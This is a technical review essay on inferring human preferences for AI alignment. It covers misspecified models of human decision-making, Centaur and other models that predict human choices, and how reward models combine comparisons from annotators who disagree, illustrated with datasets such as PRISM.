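Every model of human decision-making will be at least slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but find that in practice they usually cause only small ones. When that holds, developers can expect better models to bring them steadily closer to what people want.

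They measure a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability and grows as its probabilities get further from the right ones. In the doughnut example, the model that predicts 45% in both places has an average divergence of 0.28 from the woman's behaviour.

Hong and colleagues' negative result covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed model, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as they like to the model's predictions but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. This person behaves as the model predicts, except under one unusual reward function, where they strongly favour the exact actions in the dataset. That function is the person's true one, but an observer who doesn't know about this quirk will infer a different one. Hong and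 colleagues regard such a person as very unlikely, since the quirk has to match the dataset.

Their positive result is a bound on the average error:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

For example, if c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04. The bound requires a condition called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never push someone who already prefers chocolate back towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

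They tested the relationship on grids and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter in the game was the pad's position. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed near-optimal play put the pad in the wrong place. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers blended more of the players' actual behaviour into the model. This evidence from real people is encouraging, but the system had to infer only one number, and the blended model already contained the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

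*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that under the usual models, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function.

Potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was calculated for. Suppose the woman's true discount factor is 0.90 but the observer assumes 0.91 and finds a reward function that fits her walks. Adding 910 for reaching a street corner and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later gives another reward function that fits equally well, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. But at her true discount factor the subtraction is worth only 900, so every walk through the corner gains 10. If the café is worth 10 and the doughnut 6, that is enough to change which walk is best.

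A small error about where actions lead can cause the same problem. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person on a slippery grid who tries to move right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right, each a third of the time. A reward of 1 for every outcome has the same average, 1, as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. An observer who thinks people always move where they intend would conclude from the second reward function that this person dislikes moving right.

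By contrast, a wrong β does no harm if the person is equally reliable across all their choices, because it only rescales the rewards. Fixing β at 1 is therefore safe in that case, but not if the person's reliability varies from one kind of choice to another.

### Two measures of error

Hong and colleagues disagree with Skalse and Abate partly because they measure errors in the reward function differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They chose it because a system may use the rewards in an unknown new environment, where its performance cannot be bounded without further assumptions.

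Skalse and Abate measure how similarly two reward functions rank policies. They first remove differences that can't affect the ranking, such as potential shaping and scale, and then calculate a distance that is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the reward functions are unrelated. A small distance also limits how much a system can lose by optimising the inferred rewards instead of the true ones.

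For a single choice between two lunches, the measures can give opposite verdicts.

| True values (café, doughnut) | Inferred values | Squared distance | Ranking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6 | 20, 12 | 136 | 0 |
| 6.01, 6 | 6, 6.01 | 0.0002 | 1 |

The squared distance is large in the first row, where the system would always buy the right lunch, and tiny in the second, where it would always buy the wrong one. With β = 1, a person with the true values in the second row picks the café 50.25% of the time, while a person with the inferred values picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed behaviour is therefore enough to produce the largest possible ranking distance. This is the basic reason Skalse and Abate can prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards is safe against small errors in the observed policy.

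Ranking distance is the better measure for a system that will act on what it infers, but it can exaggerate the harm. It counts losses relative to the difference between the best and worst outcomes. If the two lunches are almost equally good, buying the wrong one counts as a complete failure even though the woman loses only 0.01.

Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. But Skalse and Abate's own theorems concern the worst case and allow almost any reward function, including one that gives 910 points for reaching a street corner. They accept that ruling out such functions in advance might avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true one is kept. Chan and colleagues probably found an approximate model good enough because their observer chose from a short list of reward functions that included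 none this odd. Developers who use a large neural network as the reward function have much less protection from them.

### Inferring biases and preferences together

The observer can treat k as another unknown instead of fixing it in advance. Suppose the three values of k in the doughnut table are equally likely at first, and the woman then chooses the doughnut four times out of 20 when she is one step before the shop. The probability of k = 0.5 rises to 65%, while that of k = 1 falls to 30% and that of k = 2 to 5%. The observer can then average over the three pairs of values for the café and the doughnut.

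Evans and colleagues do this for beliefs and types of planning as well as impatience. Their results show how an inference about one part of the model depends on the others. From Alice's walk, which ended at the doughnut shop, they infer that she either acts very randomly or fails to foresee temptation. If she fails to foresee it, then since she set out for the café, she must value it more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut once she reached the shop.

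Beth may have made the detour to the café to avoid the doughnuts, but if a nearby noodle shop is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was shut. Her walk is best explained by a strong liking for noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence of whether she likes them if she knew it was closed. An observer who inferred her beliefs first and her preferences afterwards would miss this connection between the two.

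For each walk, the model rated highest the three explanations that people gave most often. Like people, it rated temptation below false beliefs and unusual tastes, because temptation explains the walks only if the café's value falls within a narrow range. This shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but people's explanations may be wrong. Evans and colleagues name finding another standard of comparison as a priority. Their method is also limited in practice, because it checks every combination of values on a small map and can find only the biases that the researchers listed beforehand.

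Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid specifying the biases in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's whole planning process, including any biases, and used it to infer rewards. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But a trainable network only approximates planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

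## Learning human decision-making from large datasets

Researchers can train a network on a large number of recorded choices so that it learns the regularities in people's decisions, including their mistakes, without anyone having to write down how people decide or list their biases beforehand. This is imitation, with the limits already described. It also requires a lot of data, and when data were scarce, researchers had to supplement them with psychological theory.

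### Networks that start from theory

In the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition, entrants predicted what share of people would choose each of two gambles. An ordinary neural network given the payoffs and probabilities was typically wrong by about 27 percentage points (the root mean square error), probably because the dataset had only 90 problems. BEAST, a psychological model, was wrong by about 10. BEAST starts from each gamble's average payoff and adds four human tendencies, such as expecting the worst outcome.

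Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues combined the two in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). They generated about 100,000 new problems, used BEAST to predict people's choices in each, and trained a network on the predictions. They then trained the network a little further on real choices from the competition, which reduced the typical error to about 7 points.

They also collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. Starting from BEAST cut the typical error from 20 points to 13 when networks learned from only 1% of the training data, but made almost no difference when they learned from all of it.

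Ho and Griffiths describe how Peterson and colleagues used this kind of data in 2021 to find the best version of each classic theory. Expected utility theory, for example, values a gamble at Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of the payoff xᵢ. The researchers had a network learn u instead of choosing a formula for it. With the whole dataset, a network with no built-in theory predicted choices better than every existing theory. But a mixture of the classic theories did equally well and reached high accuracy with much less data.

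### Centaur

A dozen numbers are enough to describe one of these gambling problems. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model intended to predict people's choices in any experiment that can be described in words.

Binz and colleagues built Psych-101 by gathering data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices, and turning each participant's session into text. A typical transcript contains instructions to choose between two slot machines to win points, followed by a list of which machine the participant picked each time and how many points it gave.

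They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model with 70 billion parameters, on these transcripts. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained small added components, called low-rank adapters, equal to 0.15% of the model's size. They computed the loss only on participants' responses, so the model was trained to predict what people chose, not how the instructions were worded. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

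The researchers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had held out of training, measuring its average imitation loss per choice (lower is better). They also tested it on experiments that differed from those in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
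| Slot machine task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 is equivalent to giving each choice people made a probability of 64%. The equivalent probability is 56% for Llama and 57% for the task-specific models, which cognitive scientists had built for particular experiments. Centaur beat the task-specific model in all but one experiment.

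The first row of the table probably overstates how well Centaur performs relative to task-specific models. Researchers usually fit a task-specific model to some of a person's choices and test it on that person's other choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing on new people puts these models at a disadvantage. Centaur can adjust to a new person because the transcript includes all their choices so far, but a task-specific model has to use settings, such as how fast people learn, that were fitted to other people.

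### Shortcuts

People's successive choices are related, so someone who has pressed the left button nine times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns like this. When they removed the task from the transcript, Centaur still beat task-specific models, and it did worse on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

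Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur beat the task-specific models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when it had only the choices. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, although it did best with the full transcript.

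The false instruction is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur has to predict what the participant will do, and the rest of the transcript shows the participant doing the original task. A person asked to guess the next answer would also stop believing the instruction after a few lines. The results with only the sequence of choices are harder to dismiss, though they are as much evidence about the task-specific models as about Centaur.

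Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more discriminating test by training fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and cutting different parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments. In one condition, they kept the layout and the participant's choices but used generic wording in place of the details of what the participant saw and what happened after each choice. This removed 76% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so the models must have been using those details. Changing the order of the trials mattered only when each trial depended on earlier answers, as it should for a model that tracks the task.

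The criticism that the sequence of choices explains all of a model's accuracy is therefore wrong for these models, and probably for Centaur, which had the same kind of training. But past choices do explain much of the accuracy in some experiments, and a high score in those experiments is not evidence that a model has learned how people respond to the task.

### How far the predictions carry

Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly matters for familiar experiments. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants. Each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before, so more participants doing the same experiments would add little.

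They interpret this as a sign that the models are close to a noise ceiling, the best possible prediction given that people are partly random. If the woman buys a doughnut on 80% of her visits to the shop door, and nothing else about the day affects her choice, no model can have an average loss below 0.50. A reliable estimate of the ceiling shows how much a simpler theory is missing.

The results were different on eighteen unfamiliar experiments, which were not in Psych-101. The losses of eight comparable models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, which had a loss of 0.87, whereas all fourteen had beaten it on familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet therefore trust the estimated ceilings only for the kinds of experiment the models trained on.

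Some evidence suggests that Centaur itself transfers better. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested it on new tasks from a larger collection, Psych-201, and found an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is their most direct answer so far to the doubts about generality.

Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, independently tested Centaur on nine studies of how programmers read code. Its average loss was 1.63, compared with 1.85 for Llama, and it did significantly better in seven of the nine. When they removed the programmers' earlier answers, Centaur's lead grew, so it depended on those answers less than Llama did. But its lead was also large when they removed all the useful information. Centaur had trained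 on many experiments with one-character answers, so some of its advantage may just come from assigning higher probability to short answers.

### Running the model on its own

All these scores come from predicting one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. A system that simulates people has to generate the whole sequence of choices itself, and a model that predicts single choices well can still be useless for this.

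Suppose the woman eats at the café for 50 days, the cooking gets worse, and she then goes to the doughnut shop for 50 days. A model that always predicts the same lunch as the day before is right on 98 of the 99 days it can predict. But if the model is given only the first day's lunch and then runs on its own predictions, it predicts the café every day.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur for this problem. In one task, two slot machines paid out 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. People notice the change and switch machines, but Centaur, running on its own, switched only weakly and in some runs stuck with the first machine to the end. Llama switched in a more human way, even though Centaur was better at predicting single choices. Those choices came from a simulated learner instead of real people, which makes this part of the comparison less convincing.

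Binz and colleagues had also simulated the second task, and the two teams reached different conclusions. In this task, people explore an uncertain slot machine more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 and 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues measured how often it picked the better machine as the choices ran out, and found neither the effect of having more choices left nor the improvement that people show. Both results could be right, since Centaur could match people's average score while behaving differently. Testing the behaviour behind the score matters more for a developer who wants simulated annotators or users.

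In a third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people must work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had not been trained on this task, and a task-specific model was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and producing human-like ones. Centaur kept following old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do.

### Prediction without cognition

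In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment changes slightly. In their tests it recalled up to 256 digits, according to the blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), while people usually recall about seven. Science (2025) reported that critics also pointed to Centaur's superhuman reaction times.

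Centaur's failure with digits is informative because Psych-101 includes experiments on memory for digits. Centaur was trained on records of people forgetting long lists and predicted those records well, but it did not learn a memory limit that held in other settings. A developer who used it to estimate how much an overseer can keep in mind could be wrong by a factor of more than 30.

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that Centaur's method rules nothing out, whereas a theory of memory rules out, for example, memories that become easier to recall as time passes. The method could probably fit data from creatures with that kind of memory just as well. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with only 35%. That shows what the model learned from human data, but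 the objection is about what the same method would have learned from other data.

Orr and colleagues also point out that nobody has given the text versions of the experiments to people. The originals often involved pictures and time pressure, whereas Centaur receives a text description of what happened, so the comparison is between people and a model doing different tasks.

*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), from the same group, argues that Centaur isn't general at all. In every experiment, Centaur reads the start of a story about a participant and predicts the next word. The group counts the procedure as part of the task, so under their definition the 160 experiments are one task with 160 different openings. But no text predictor is general under this definition, however accurate it is, so the argument doesn't bear on whether Centaur's predictions are reliable in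 a new setting.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, support the related criticism that fitting people's behaviour well is weak evidence that a model reaches its answers the way people do. They gave other language models a description of how one well-known experiment works, without training them on people's choices in it. Some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur, so systems built very differently can fit equally well.

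Much of this dispute is about whether Centaur is a step towards a theory of the mind. That question matters to developers who want to infer preferences, though not to those who only need predictions. Inferring preferences requires a decision procedure that is separate from the reward function, and Centaur has no identifiable part that corresponds to either.

### General language models as simulated people

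Most people who use language models to stand in for human participants use an ordinary chatbot rather than Centaur. Binz and colleagues' 2026 study suggests that this is a poor choice. They used Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, to compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models that had been post-trained to act as assistants.

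Post-training made the models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. Fit fell by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These effects are small, but in successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even though the base models kept improving.

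The assistants' most probable answer matched people's choices less often than the base models' did, which overconfidence alone should not cause. Overconfidence would only increase the assistants' loss, because people vary and a model that gives 99% to one answer has a high loss whenever someone picks another.

The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This would fit an earlier finding by Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) that language models overestimate how rational people are. When those models simulated or predicted choices between gambles, their answers favoured the higher average payoff more often than people's choices did. Binz and colleagues tested only open models from three families, so the size of the effect in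 the leading commercial systems is unknown, though nothing in the trend suggests that it has disappeared.

Developers often try to make a chatbot more human by giving it a persona, such as the age, nationality and education of the person it should imitate. On Psych-201, personas had almost no effect on the accuracy of predictions about individuals, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. They helped no more in studies of development, where age is known to matter.

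Part of this has less damning explanations. Demographic facts are often weak evidence about a single choice. If 60% of younger people and 40% of older people pick an option, and the two groups are equally large, knowing someone's age can reduce the average loss only from 0.69 to 0.67. The transcripts also included each person's earlier responses, which may already have contained most of the useful information in the persona.

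Personas may still be useful for surveys, where the aim is usually to get the totals right. Binz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which personas produced realistic answers for whole populations. But matching totals is much easier than predicting each person's answer. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a question, and a model answers yes for a random 60% of its simulated respondents. The model reproduces the survey result perfectly, but on average it matches a person's own answer only 52% of the time.

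Training on the right data could help, as it did for Centaur. Oh and Gobet list several models trained on data from outside laboratory experiments, including Socrates, trained on large social science surveys, and HumanLLM, trained on social media. These models still need to be tested on predicting what a particular person did, the kind of test that exposed the problem with personas.

### Predicting expert judgement

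For AI safety, some of the most useful human choices to predict are experts' decisions about which research is worth doing. In TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), models choose between two proposals for safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

With so few pairs, random guessing would do that well about one time in 25, and the 60% is the best result among several models, so it is weak evidence that any of them could predict the experts at all. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below chance.

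Being better at research has therefore not made models better at predicting which research experts prefer. The human figure also shows that people would disagree with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs, so the target is itself uncertain. When a model disagrees with a label, it may have mispredicted what the experts prefer, or it may have judged the research better than they did. Both cases lower the score equally.

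### What a good predictor still lacks

A network that predicts choices well can help researchers find a decision procedure. In one study, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues asked another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. As a formal model, this strategy fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur.

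The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In every case, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies produced a model that people can read and that fits as well as Centaur. Ho and Griffiths describe earlier work that used the same approach on more than 10 million judgements about whom a self-driving car should hit if it cannot avoid a collision. The comparison showed which features of the situation people were responding to, whereas a network that only predicted the judgements would have been of little use to anyone designing a car.

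A readable account of how people choose doesn't show which choices are mistakes. Researchers can identify mistakes in the product experiment because they know how reliable each expert was, and in many Psych-101 experiments because participants knew they were supposed to win points. Centaur's training didn't use this information. It rewarded the model equally for predicting good choices and mistakes, and the model's output doesn't distinguish between them.

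Suppose a future version of Centaur predicted the woman's lunches as well as anyone could, with an 80% chance that she chooses the doughnut at the shop door and a 10% chance three steps before it. An observer could also use it to predict her choice at distances that nobody had recorded. If it predicted 11% for one step before the shop, and the observer trusted that figure, the discounting model from the previous section would fit best with k = 1 and would value the café well above the doughnut. But the three predictions would fit just as well if she really wanted different things in different places, so they would not determine which lunch a system should order for her.

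## Combining data from people who disagree

The woman's lunches are all one person's choices. Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons from many annotators, who may want different things.

Suppose answer A is worth 1 more than answer B to 80% of people, and B is worth 10 more than A to the other 20%. With β = 1, someone in the majority picks A 73.1% of the time, and someone in the minority almost never does. A therefore wins 0.8 × 73.1%, or about 58%, of comparisons. A single reward model fitted to these comparisons assigns A a reward 0.34 higher than B's, so training moves the system towards A. But B is worth 1.2 more on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1).

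How strongly the minority feels has little effect on the comparisons. If B were worth only 1 more than A to them, A would win 64% of the time. At 10 more, A wins 58% of the time, and at 1,000 more it would still win 58%, because the minority already picks B almost every time at 10.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' answers but is missing from the reward model's input. It includes who the annotator is and which instructions they followed. They prove that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the fitted rewards rank options by their Borda count, a quantity from a well-known voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating another option:

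BC(a) = average over b of P(a over b)

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 70%, and the reward model puts B first even though A wins every head-to-head contest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda count. Removing C from the data would also make A win, even though nobody ranks C first. But B is arguably the better compromise, since 40% of people put A last and nobody puts B last.

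Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The two rankings can differ when a few people care far more about one option than about the rest. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

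Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average value from pooled comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it uses.

### How much value pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. Everyone's values lie between 0 and 1. The 80/20 example fits this scale if each person's worse answer is worth 0, all values are divided by 10, and β is raised to 10 to keep the choices the same. A is then worth 0.08 on average and B 0.2, so the ratio for a system that always gives A is 0.2/0.08 = 2.5.

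If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many options. This is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 5 for β = 10. A variation on the example shows why. If the minority is about 32% of people instead of 20%, A and B each win half of the comparisons, exactly as they would if nobody cared. Yet B is worth 4.6 times as much on average. With many options, only one of them the minority's favourite, a method that sees nothing but even splits can only guess which one it is.

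For large β, the distortion of standard RLHF and direct preference optimisation can be at least about β, twice the minimum. Developers normally limit how far the system may drift from its starting point, and with this limit the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most of the comparisons involve an answer that the limit rules out. The reward model then fits those comparisons well at the expense of the answers the system can choose between.

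These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't show how much value real systems lose.

### Ways to represent disagreement

Liu and colleagues argue that the main statistical difficulty is deciding whether to estimate an average, a value for each group, a value for each person, or some robust compromise.

A common approach is to give each annotator j a separate rationality parameter:

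P(A over B) = σ(βⱼ(r(A) − r(B)))

This method needs a record of who gave each answer, and it assumes that everyone wants the same thing but some people choose it more reliably than others. Suppose a developer fits it to many answers from each person in the 80/20 example, with no β below zero. In the best fit, B is better and the majority choose at random, which gives an average loss of 0.55 per choice. If instead A is better and the minority choose at random, the loss is 0.60. The method therefore picks the answer with the higher average value, but only by treating 80% of people as having no preference. Allowing negative values of β would fit everyone's answers, but it would describe one group as reliably choosing what it doesn't want.

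A personalised reward model lets the rewards themselves differ. Liu and colleagues give one version:

P(A over B) = σ(vᵀΘφ(A) − vᵀΘφ(B))

Here v is a list of numbers describing the annotator, φ(A) is a list describing the answer, and Θ is a table of weights linking the two. If v has 20 numbers and φ has 4,096, Θ has 81,920 entries, far too many to learn from a few comparisons per person. Developers therefore require Θ to have low rank, which assumes that people differ in only a few ways. If they differ in two ways, 8,232 numbers are enough. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) provides some evidence for this assumption. It found that people judged faces on shared dimensions and differed in how much weight they gave each one, though the pattern was different for art.

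Developers can also personalise by group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, trained one policy that takes account of a user's groups, which may overlap. With enough data, it achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee for every group at once, and it can do much better for groups whose members share a favourite. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from real ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. The developer must define the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.

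If nobody recorded who gave each answer, a reward model can still predict a range of values. In one version of distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and fit them with

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tried this on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between the predicted means accounted for 89% of the variation in value when they used only the helpfulness data, 77% for harmlessness, and 53% for the two combined. The drop revealed a conflict in the combined data that the model had no labels for.

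The predicted range can also make a system more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. With the better version of the method, ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

Finally, developers can choose a voting rule explicitly. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. This corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is the lowest any method can guarantee, even with a limit on drift. Maximal lotteries still picks A in the 80/20 example, because A wins the only head-to-head comparison.

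| Method | What it needs | Result in the 80/20 example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate β for each annotator | Many answers from each identified annotator | B, with the majority treated as guessing |
| Reward models for people or groups | Information about annotators and about each user | A for the majority, B for the minority |
| Predicted distributions | Comparisons only | A has the higher mean |
| Maximal lotteries | Win rates between the candidate answers | A |

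### PRISM and newer datasets

Older datasets often lack the information that personalisation requires. Anthropic's dataset, for instance, doesn't show which of its 115 annotators made which comparison. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) was designed to provide this information. Participants first described their background, their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then held about six conversations each, some on controversial subjects. In each conversation, they rated answers from up to four models to their opening message, and afterwards they explained their choices.

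Two newer datasets cover more of the world. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, which has a median of 26 conversations per annotator. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn people's answers to an international values survey into comparisons between chatbot replies.

| Dataset | Whose preferences | What it contains |
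|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries | 68,371 ratings of answers from 21 models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English |
| PLURAL | 2,000 survey respondents, 100 in each of 20 countries | About 500,000 synthetic comparisons |

Agarwal and colleagues point out that over 65% of PRISM's participants are white and over 40% come from the US or UK. A weakness of their own dataset is that no respondent saw the replies they supposedly preferred. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged models trained on it to be more typical of their country's values. This is evidence about national averages, but it doesn't show whether the comparisons match what each respondent would have chosen.

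People also can't express a preference for an answer they aren't shown. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked one model for four answers representing diverse values, this rose to 60%. They then fine-tuned models towards particular values, with an AI judge choosing the preferred answers. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers beat models without this training little more often than chance, while those fine-tuned on the more varied answers won about 70–90% of the time.

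### How much background explains

Groups differ on average. In PRISM, one model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. But rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people. In a survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement about values within each of five countries, so a person's country is a weak predictor of which answer they will prefer.

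In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in their ratings of harm, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from differences between the requests being rated, so even a perfect description of the annotators would have left it unexplained.

Short personal records also help little. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher. Adding personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole population improved it by 1.11 points. Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but about six conversations were too few to estimate this preference well for each person. Their stated priorities, such as factuality or creativity,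 did not predict it either. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, so a specific request may be more useful than a general questionnaire.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of an annotator's past judgements and asked them to predict new ones. Predictions were about 4 points more accurate with eight of the annotator's own examples than with eight of someone else's. For judgements of harmlessness, though, always guessing the annotator's most common label worked about as well. Specialised methods add a little more. *P-GenRM* (2026) improved on earlier personalised reward models by 2–3% on average. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests predictions of individual users' preferences, the best model scored below 76%.

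*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the most direct test by asking people themselves. It brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was trained on the participant's own ratings as well as everyone else's, the second was trained only on the pooled ratings, and the third had no extra training. The fourth was given a description of the participant in its instructions.

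| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with no extra training (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| No extra training | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a varied group of people, and only about 1.5 points came from tailoring the model to the individual. The descriptions probably did badly because they led to shorter answers. Outdated data is unlikely to explain why tailoring helped so little, since 92% of participants agreed that what they wrote about their preferences in 2023 still applied.

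A small average gain could still include large gains for a few people. A model that learned to tell low-income students about Pell Grants would become more accurate on only a small share of comparisons, even if the grants mattered a great deal to those students. PRISM's participants also chose what to talk to the models about, and they may rarely have asked questions where their circumstances changed the right answer.

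### Comparing strength of preference

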